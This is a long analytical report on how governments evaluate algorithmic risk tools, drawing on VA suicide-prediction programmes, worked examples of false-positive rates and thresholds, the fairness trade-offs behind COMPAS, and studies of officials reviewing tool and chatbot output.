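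In both studies, the researchers put each call entirely in either the training set or the test set. This is a weaker test than using new callers, because someone who rings twice can appear in both sets. That overlap is hard to prevent on an anonymous helpline. It matters a great deal for the VA, whose line has enough frequent callers to need a special unit, because a voice model could learn to recognise them. The VA could at least put all calls from one phone number in the same set, since its system already uses phone numbers to identify callers with complex needs.

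Results elsewhere are no stronger. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won a competition on detecting risk in adolescents' speech with an accuracy of 74 percent. A systematic review, *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), includes a study in which speech models scored only 0.62 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, on several sets of phone recordings. The models didn't transfer reliably even between similar-looking datasets. In another study in the review, accuracy was 66 percent from speech alone and 94 percent when the researchers added other information about the person. This supports the VA's plan to link data, but also suggests that voice might contribute less than the project's title implies.

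Reviews of models that predict later suicide, mostly from health records, are less encouraging. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Bradley Belsher and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the models it reviewed looked accurate overall, but usually no more than 1 percent of the people they flagged later died by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Matthew Spittal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm had been rated low risk by the algorithms.

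Human assessments of suicide risk aren't reliable either. Ma and colleagues cite a Swedish review that found no suicide-risk questionnaire accurate enough to use alone. A fair test would therefore compare the software with responders on the same calls and check both against what happened to the callers later. The VA is unusually well placed to do this. In *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*, Hannemann, Katz and colleagues followed 158,927 VA patients for up to a year after a first call between 2010 and 2015, and also had the responders' risk ratings. If the VA has kept recordings from a later period, it could run its software on them and see whether the scores add anything to those ratings. Some correct warnings would still look wrong because an intervention had worked, but this would affect the responders' ratings as well as the software's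 scores.

### REACH VET's monthly list

Once a month, REACH VET scores patients' suicide risk from variables in their health records, whether or not they have called a crisis line, and lists the top 0.1 percent. A coordinator at each VA hospital sees the local names on a dashboard and works with the patients' clinicians, who review their care, contact them and draw up individual safety plans. According to Nextgov/FCW, the conversations are unscripted, and veterans can decline whatever the clinician offers.

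By September 2025 the program had identified more than 130,000 veterans, according to Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says*. Clinicians presumably already know many of these veterans well, and in those cases the flag is mainly a reminder to check on the patient.

John McCarthy and colleagues published the main evaluation in October 2021, using a triple-difference design. They measured how outcomes changed after patients reached the top tier, compared this with the change among patients who ranked slightly lower, and then compared that gap with the gap before the program existed. The extra comparisons matter because people tend to reach the top of such a list at their worst moment, and some would have improved anyway. A simple before-and-after study would have counted that improvement as an effect of REACH VET.

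The VA program was associated with more engagement in treatment, more documented safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions, fewer days with emergency visits and fewer nonfatal suicide attempts, according to Government Executive (2025). These results don't include fewer deaths by suicide. Deaths are much rarer than attempts, so a real effect would be harder to detect, but on this evidence the VA shouldn't describe the program as proven to save lives. The study also tested the list of patients and the outreach together, so clinicians might have achieved much the same by telephoning patients chosen in a simpler way.

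Even so, this is far better evidence than anyone has for voice analysis of crisis calls. The consequence of a flag is also mild. Most people on the list would not have died by suicide that month, but being flagged usually leads only to a phone call from a clinician and an offer of help they can refuse.

The bigger problem is that many veterans at risk aren't in the records. About 60 percent of veterans who die by suicide had received no care from the VA's health system in the previous two years, according to figures the department gave Nextgov/FCW. REACH VET can't help them, however good its model is. The crisis line can, because anyone can call it. This is probably the best argument for investing in the calls. But the VA will have the least linked data about these callers, so software that depends heavily on health records would be weakest where the line can add the most.

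### Women's risk factors and version 2.0

In 2024 The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, reported that the REACH VET model gave extra weight to being a white man. The model also had terms for "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but no equivalent for women, according to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. It left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and violence by an intimate partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24 percent from 2020 to 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

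Men die by suicide more often than women, so a model built to find the patients at highest risk will list more men, and weighting men more heavily is not in itself a mistake. The stronger criticism is that if the model has several predictors of risk for men and few for women, it will rank women less accurately against each other as well as lower overall. This effect could be hard to see in a single accuracy figure, because most VA patients are men.

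Version 2.0, which the VA introduced in 2025, includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity. The new factors should help, but only when they are in the veteran's record, so a woman who hasn't told anyone at the VA about military sexual trauma will get no additional weight for it. One in three women veterans tells a VA provider about such trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest that the share who experienced it may be more than two in three.

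Because the list always takes the top 0.1 percent, each person the new factors add displaces someone else. The VA therefore needs to know whether the new list is better, as well as whether it includes more women. Evan Carey, acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told lawmakers that the department updated the model to keep its performance high. For the most useful evidence, the VA could run both versions on the same old records and calculate what percentage of the women who later attempted suicide each version would have listed, and the same for men.

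### What a wrong flag would cost a caller

Most people would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one caller who is about to die, which is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. Ma and colleagues suggest using their model to pick calls for a supervisor to review, to decide whom to call back first, or to remind an operator to finish the assessment. A mistaken flag would waste a few minutes. The VA's silent monitors could also use flags to find calls where a responder seems to have missed something, instead of relying on a small sample.

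An emergency dispatch can save someone who has already taken an overdose and stopped talking. It can also bring police officers to the door of a frightened person who may own a gun, or lead to an unwanted hospital stay that the person may have to explain to an employer. Little research has measured how often each of these happens. NIH RePORTER's *A Multi-Method Examination of Veteran Crisis Line Emergency Dispatches* describes a VA-funded study that set out to fill this gap, citing both the life-saving potential of dispatches and their "possible negative consequences". Without data on these outcomes, the VA can't say how many unwanted visits it would accept to prevent one death. Because only a small share of callers are in immediate danger, even a fairly accurate model would produce mostly false alarms.

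The safest rule would let a flag lead to another question or bring a supervisor onto the call, but never be the reason for a dispatch. The line's present policy is close to this, since responders send help only when they can't reduce the danger themselves. But the rule would be hard to follow, because a responder who ignored a red warning would have to explain why if the caller died, and sending the police would feel safer for her career.

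Seeing what a flag was based on would help responders. In 2024, the VA was still developing another suicide-prevention tool, which searches clinicians' notes for patients who have both a gun and an opioid use disorder. It planned to have a clinician read the notes behind each flag. Similarly, a flag based on a caller's words could show the responder the relevant sentence. Responders could not check a flag based on the 50 acoustic measurements in Su and colleagues' model this way, because they cannot judge whether the "spectral skewness" of a voice is worrying.

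Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a use of live flagging in which errors do much less harm. When there is a queue, the American charity uses an algorithm to sort incoming texts by severity. In one example from 2017, the algorithm flagged a texter who wrote that they had just taken an overdose. If it wrongly moves someone up the queue, the others wait a little longer. This approach would suit the VA's chat service better than its phone line, because people using the chat do sometimes give up before a responder replies.

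Even software that never flags a caller wrongly could do harm if callers don't want it listening. Ma and colleagues kept all recordings inside the Lebanese helpline because a voice identifies the speaker and, unlike a transcript, can't be edited to hide that. Callers to the Chinese hotline heard an automated message that their calls would be recorded and analysed anonymously. The VA project couldn't offer the same anonymity if it linked calls to other databases. Veterans may accept that a supervisor sometimes listens in but still object to a permanent score beside their name, especially if they fear losing their guns or their security clearance. The VA previously considered asking all patients whether they had access to a firearm but decided that the question could cause similar worry.

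An accuracy study can include only people who called, so it would miss those who stop calling. Those people could lose an important route to care. Nearly 80 percent of callers had contact with behavioural health services in the month after their call, compared with 43 percent in the month before, according to Public Health Post's *Answering the Call*. Some of them would have sought care anyway, because people often look for several kinds of help in a crisis. But software that made the score a little more accurate but discouraged even a few percent of callers could easily do more harm than good. The VA should tell callers about the analysis, let them refuse it and stay on the call, and monitor whether more of them hang up or withhold their names.

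### The inspector general's warning on generative AI

In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, posed a potential risk to patients. The memorandum did not examine REACH VET or the crisis-line project. Clinicians can give the chat tools patient information, use the answers to support medical decisions, and copy the text into health records. The inspectors found that the VA's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks, and that the officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with its National Center for Patient Safety.

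VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that "decisions about patient care are always made by the appropriate VA staff", according to Nextgov/FCW. Even if that is true, a psychiatrist who reads an AI summary and then decides for herself can't take account of a suicidal remark that the summary left out.

The VA Office of Inspector General published its full review, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the model left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and about a sixth of those omissions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. They also searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This offers little reassurance, because the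 system had no category for AI errors and the VA could not tell which records staff had written with AI.

That gap could also affect suicide prediction. Tools that search clinicians' notes for warning signs depend on a clinician having written down what the patient said. If a chat tool wrote the note and left out a mention of a gun, the search would miss it, and nobody could later find the other notes with the same fault.

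The department said more in its formal reply than in its press statement. It agreed to the inspectors' recommendations, though only "in principle" to the one on defining which clinical uses of the tools are allowed. It promised performance checks before deployment, continued monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use, and it is working to add AI errors to the safety reporting system. The target date for all of this is April 2027.

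## How thresholds and rare outcomes produce errors

A single accuracy figure for the VA's crisis-line software would be nearly useless. So few callers are in immediate danger that the software could classify almost all callers correctly and still miss everyone in danger.

### A crisis line with 200 emergencies in 100,000 calls

A hypothetical crisis line gets 100,000 calls a year, 200 of them from people in immediate danger. Its software has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

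| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 9,980 | 10,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 89,820 | 89,860 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 160 of the 10,140 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 1.6 percent. The software would give responders around 62 false alarms for every real emergency it flagged, and it would miss 40 of the 200 emergencies. It classifies 89,980 of the 100,000 calls correctly, an accuracy of about 90 percent. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.8 percent accurate but miss all 200 emergencies.

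A flagged call is about eight times as likely as the average call to be an emergency. The multiple comes from the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity (0.8) divided by the false-positive rate (0.1), the share of non-emergencies that the software flags. This ratio multiplies the odds, so a flag raises the odds of an emergency from 1:499 to 8:499, which is still a small chance.

Real suicide models have similar ratios. In a 2025 review of these models, Spittal and colleagues calculated average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They also calculated that, with a ratio of 10, 0.1 percent of flags would be right in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17 percent of flags for suicide and 66 percent of flags for further self-harm would be right. One real model in the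 review, for veterans in psychiatric hospitals, had a positive predictive value of 1.6 percent, the same as the invented software.

A developer can also honestly report much better figures if the test sample has a higher base rate. If someone tested the invented software on 100 emergencies and 100 ordinary calls, it would flag 80 of the emergencies and 10 of the ordinary calls, so 89 percent of its flags would be right. Spittal and colleagues warn about studies that use such half-and-half samples. The best model for Lebanon's helpline was right in 16 of its 22 flags, in a test where 18 of the 60 calls were high-risk. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the invented line, about 1 flag in 80 would be right.

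### What a different threshold would change

The crisis line's manager could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to miss fewer emergencies. These are invented results for three thresholds, and the middle one is the threshold used above.

| Cut-off | Emergencies found | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | 1,996 | 4.8% |
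| Middle | 160 | 40 | 9,980 | 1.6% |
| Loose | 190 | 10 | 29,940 | 0.6% |

Moving the threshold from strict to middle finds 60 more emergencies and adds 7,984 false alarms, or 133 for each extra emergency. Moving it from middle to loose finds another 30, with 665 more false alarms for each. The number of false alarms per extra emergency rises because the emergencies that are easiest to recognise are already above the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, while a better model could improve every row of the table.

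A very selective list can also miss most cases. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of mental health patients in which the 5 percent with the highest scores accounted for 48 percent of suicides over the next 90 days. Risk was highly concentrated in that group, but more than half of the people who died by suicide were outside it.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The choice of row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and q the probability that a particular case is real. Acting is a mistake only if the case is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the case is real, so its expected cost is q × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

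(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN,

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If it is 200 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.5 percent. The same formula can be used to calculate the ratio from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An agency that sets a cut-off makes the same kind of judgement, even if nobody there has written it down.

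If the invented crisis line decides that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, each false alarm cancels out 1/200 of an emergency found. The middle cut-off is then worth 160 − 9,980/200, or about 110 emergencies, compared with 90 for the strict cut-off and 40 for the loose one. The same paper calls this quantity, divided by the number of cases, the net benefit. If the line decided instead that a miss was only ten times as bad, perhaps because each flag sent police to someone's home, all three cut-offs would have a negative net benefit, and the line would do less harm by switching the software off.

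The right threshold depends on the probability that a call at the cut-off is an emergency, which is lower than the average for all flagged calls. About 1.6 percent of calls above the middle cut-off are emergencies, but only 0.7 percent of those between the middle and strict cut-offs are. An agency that looked only at the average could set its threshold too low.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, includes non-monetary costs such as wasted time and the severity of an illness, but warns that all costs must be measured against the same baseline. The cost of a miss is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm that followed. If a programme of phone calls prevents one suicide attempt in six, the cost of not calling someone who goes on to attempt suicide is one-sixth of the harm of an attempt.

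### Offering help and imposing confinement

A fairly inaccurate flag can justify an offer of help. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how accurate a model must be to justify its cost in American primary care. For safety planning and follow-up calls, which cost about $96 a patient, a positive predictive value of 0.07 percent for death by suicide, or about one correct flag in 1,400, was enough. For cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088 a patient, the required value was 0.2 percent. These estimates include the money and time spent on false alarms but not the distress or lost trust they cause, so they suit offers that patients can easily refuse.

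Spittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would prefer hospitals to assess the needs of everyone treated for self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had argued that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what the flag leads to. They also prefer to give clinicians a probability rather than label patients high-risk. A clinician could then, for example, require a higher probability before admitting someone with strong support at home.

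Seyedsalehi and Fazel are right that consequences matter, and their argument supports REACH VET's phone calls much better than it would support an emergency dispatch. But they acknowledge that they knew of no prospective study of how using a suicide prediction model affects patients, so the benefits in these calculations are still partly guesswork. A hospital that has the resources to help everyone in a high-risk group may not need a ranking.

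Confinement requires a far higher threshold. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. By that measure, a month of detention does a certain harm and prevents an equal one with probability q, so the two balance only when q is 100 percent. Putting two equal harms into the formula would give a threshold of 50 percent, but this is the baseline mistake Elkan warns about, because it ignores the harm of jail to a detainee who would have attacked someone.

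Even the defendants whom risk tools rate as most dangerous fall far below that threshold. Stevenson and Mayson cite research on one widely used tool in which the highest-risk defendants had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to expect to prevent one such offence. Giving less weight to an accused person's suffering would lower the threshold, but Stevenson and Mayson argue that the ban on punishing people before trial rules this out.

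A prison service can more easily justify its decisions about where to place convicted people. Their sentences already justify confinement, so a false positive means that a prisoner is held in a stricter prison instead of a more relaxed one. That difference can still be large for the prisoner.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about indefinite commitment to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the harms of error without using numbers. In an ordinary civil case, the side with slightly stronger evidence wins, so the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. The court required stronger evidence for commitment because wrongly confining someone can harm that person far more than wrongly failing to confine them harms the state. It did not require the criminal standard, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet it and partly because a seriously ill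 person left without treatment also suffers.

A standard of proof is different from a risk threshold. A state could have excellent evidence that someone has a 5 percent chance of hurting another person, and a judge would still have to decide whether 5 percent was enough.

### Equal reliability with unequal false alarms

A tool can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag one of them more often. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both claims could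 be true, using this identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and TPR is the true-positive rate, or sensitivity, which is the share of true cases the tool finds. For each true case it finds, the tool also produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average, or one if half its flags are right. Dividing the false alarms by the number of non-cases gives the FPR. If PPV and TPR are the same across groups, a group with a higher base rate has more false alarms for its size and fewer non-cases to divide them by, so its FPR is higher.

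Suppose a tool has a TPR of 0.6 and a PPV of 0.5 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| True cases | 300 | 150 |
| True cases found | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 180 | 90 |
| Non-cases | 700 | 850 |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 11% |

A flag is right half the time in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of true cases in each. But it is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as in group B. If each flag meant 100 extra days in strict custody, harmless people would serve an average of 26 extra days in group A and 11 in group B.

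Chouldechova studied 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. To lower the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) equal across the two groups, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

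The recorded base rates may be misleading. As Chouldechova points out, American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in the figures available to her, so many people who reoffend never appear in the data. If police catch offenders from one group more often, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score that looks equally reliable for both groups may then be less reliable for one of them.

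### Which measure should govern

The main alternative to equal error rates is calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. Making them equal generally requires different cut-offs for different groups, so two people with the same risk could get different treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a higher false-positive rate for one group could mean that an agency is holding that group to a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or just that the group has a higher base rate.

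The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a related argument using an example of people holding coins with known chances of landing heads. A predictor that uses each coin's chances treats everyone alike and could not do better, but its error rates can still differ between groups. One reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that equal error rates are still relevant to many systems in use, even though fairness doesn't always require them. The reply is persuasive for prisons because a prisoner's true chances, unlike the coins', are unknown, and the prison service has to estimate them from records that may be unfair.

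Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. She treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. In the example above, the ratio is the same in group A (180 to 120) and group B (90 to 60), so her measure would give no reason to suspect unfairness even though the false-positive rates are far apart.

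Equalising error rates can also harm some people without helping anyone. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate raises its false-positive rate to match the other group's. If a flag meant detention, this change would lead to the detention of additional harmless people and the release of no one. Separate cut-offs by race could also face the strict scrutiny that American courts apply to racial classifications, although Hellman thinks the law is less of an obstacle than many people assume.

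Improving the predictions avoids some of this conflict. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) take scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and compute a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the differences in average score among people with the same outcome. This sum equals the score's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the cases and its share of the non-cases. A fairness adjustment that leaves the error unchanged therefore only moves unfairness from one measure to the other, while better predictions reduce the total. Unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, so an agency would still need to report each measure separately.

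The best error measure depends on what the flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests looking at false-negative rates when a flag leads to a second look, false-positive rates when it leads to detention, and calibration when a doctor uses the score to make a decision. A tool that offers help mainly harms the people it misses, while a tool that confines people mainly harms those it wrongly flags. A prison service should therefore publish false-positive rates by group even if its score is well calibrated.

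Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about fair algorithms is misdirected because statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. That is a good reason to study what officials do with the flags in addition to those properties. But without false-positive rates, nobody would know to ask why harmless people in one group were spending more time in strict custody.

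### When people disagree about the right answer

These calculations need a right answer to check against, but people may not agree on one for a label such as "relates to DEI". Medicine has a milder version of the problem. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court observed that whether someone is mentally ill and dangerous depends on how experts interpret the facts.

An agency can still learn a lot by writing a definition and having several people apply it to a random sample of projects, without seeing the software's answers or each other's. Suppose two reviewers label 200 projects. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 120, and they disagree about the other 40, with each saying yes to 20. They agree on 80 percent of the projects. But each reviewer said yes to 30 percent, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a common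 measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (80 − 58)/(100 − 58), or about 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On each of the 40 disputed projects, the software will contradict one of the reviewers whatever it answers, so its average agreement with the two across all the projects can't exceed 90 percent. If a vendor claims 97 percent on the same projects, someone has probably removed the hard cases or let one person settle them. The agency should report the software's results separately for the agreed and the disputed projects. If most of the flags are on disputed projects, the agency needs to clarify its definition more than it needs to improve the model.

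Good agreement would not make the criterion a sensible one, since reviewers might apply even Fox's very broad idea of DEI quite consistently.

The sample must also include applications the software did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones gives no estimate of how many it missed. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged ones and agree with 140 flags, which suggests that about 700 of the 1,000 are right. They also check 200 of the 9,000 unflagged applications and find 6 that meet the definition, which suggests that the software missed about 270. Its sensitivity is then 700 out of 970, or 72 percent. Because the estimate of 270 is based on only six applications, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to nearly 600.

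### Figures an agency should publish

Even researchers often omit basic information. Only 9 of the 53 studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed used a recognised reporting guideline, and only 11 gave details of how they had defined their risk groups. An outsider would need these figures to judge a government system:

- The numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in actual use, with an explanation of how the agency determined which cases were real and which numbers are estimates.
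- The base rate among the people or projects the agency screens, and the base rate in the test sample if it was different.
- The threshold, the relative costs of the two kinds of error that it implies, and the results at a stricter and a looser threshold.
- For risk scores, the AUC and a comparison of predicted with actual risk at each level of the score. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked this second check.
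- The false-positive rate, false-negative rate and positive predictive value for each major group, with the number of cases behind each figure.
- For contested categories, the written definition, the level of agreement between reviewers, and the results for disputed and unflagged cases.
- What happened to people after a flag, including those whom the system flagged wrongly.

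## When an official reviews the machine's output

Agencies rarely publish figures like these. When asked about errors, they more often answer that a person makes the final decision. Evan Carey of the VA similarly told lawmakers in 2025 that after a tool identifies a veteran, a human makes contact or "first reviews the information and decides if outreach is necessary", according to Government Executive.

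How much protection an official's review gives depends on what the official sees, when they see it and what they can do about it. But Helming and Marsh found in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* that many guidelines on using AI in government tell people to check the output without specifying what the check should involve.

### Four ways to involve an official

An official might judge the case first and see the score afterwards, or see the score from the start. She might review only the cases the software flags. Or she might have no real choice but to approve. These arrangements can catch different errors.

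| Arrangement | Can she catch a false positive? | Can she catch a false negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides first, then sees the score | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the score first | Yes, if she looks for contrary evidence | Yes, if she looks for contrary evidence |
| Reviews only flagged cases | Yes | No |
| Can only approve | No | No |

A reviewer who reads only flagged cases cannot catch the ones the software missed. On the invented crisis line, a perfect reviewer would remove all 9,980 false alarms but still miss the 40 emergencies that the software did not flag. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed one in ten of the flagged emergencies would cut the number found from 160 to 144, lowering sensitivity from 80 to 72 percent.

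The CRANE funding call had the reverse problem, because its reviewers could reject a weak proposal but could not reinstate a good one that the AI had already screened out.

The acting chair of the NEH, whom DOGE overruled and did not tell about ChatGPT, was close to the last row of the table.

There is some support for having people decide before they see the machine's output, but they can still abandon a correct first answer. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent cutoff. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 percent (38 of 560), but the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate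 must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Whether an official decides before or after seeing the machine's output may matter less than one would hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources. Deciding first still has the advantage of leaving a record of what the official thought before seeing the output.

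### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that a child would go into foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score reached 18, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

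The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the model, often zeros for families that did have a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score workers saw with the one they should have seen for 11,802 reports.

Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. When they investigated, the county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others.

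Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 66 percent of all reports marked mandatory and 57 percent of those marked mandatory by mistake. That was a modest correction, though some of these families would have been visited anyway, since workers investigated about 45 percent of reports overall.

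The study is encouraging but has limits. The "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated with the right data, so matching it doesn't prove that a worker was right about the child. Most of the errors were small. Workers were also well placed to notice this kind of fault, because they could open the county's records and see the history that the model had counted as zero. Checking the records would not have helped if the data had been right but the model had given them the wrong weight, as New Mexico's prison form did.

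De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that experience mattered too, since these workers had learned to screen reports before there was a score. Nobody knows whether workers who have always had a score would do as well.

### The judge who mostly ignored the score

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, the score made very little difference. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the estimates into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment only when the case number ended in an even digit, which in effect made the choice random (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

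The early data cover 1,891 cases. The judge released people on a signature in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 with it, about three-quarters of each group. The score may have made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but Imai and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same researchers, tested whether the recommendation made decisions more accurate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 24 percent when the judge had, so it had some influence. But it did not significantly improve accuracy. Following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for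 more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

In Dane County, a human did make the decision, and made it better than the tool. That supports keeping the judge, but it is a poor reason to buy the tool. However, the trial appears to have involved only one judge, and another might have deferred to the score or ignored it and made worse decisions.

Officials' overrides can also reflect prejudice. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants. People overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, according to a summary in Human-AI Coevolution. But they were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. If a tool makes the same number of mistakes about two groups and officials correct only the mistakes about one of them, their corrections will bias the final decisions.

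The stereotype effect did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may return as memories of the scandal fade.

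### Checking a language model's advice

These studies were done before large language models spread through government offices. A risk score is a number, while a language model writes a fluent answer that looks like a colleague's.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers were employed by nonprofits and weren't public officials, but they had to apply government rules. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

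Without help, the caseworkers got 49 percent right. With a chatbot that was 96 to 100 percent accurate, they averaged 76 percent. Even the worst chatbots, which were 53 to 73 percent accurate, raised the average to 57 percent.

The caseworkers were poor at catching wrong suggestions. On 35 questions for which some people had seen an incorrect suggestion, those who saw it got about 19 percent right, compared with 38 percent for the control group. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered without a suggestion. Accuracy on these fell from 75 to 30 percent.

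They couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, either. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Years of experience made little difference. They also rejected plenty of good advice. On hard questions, people whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the results because they considered this inattention a fair reflection of working conditions.

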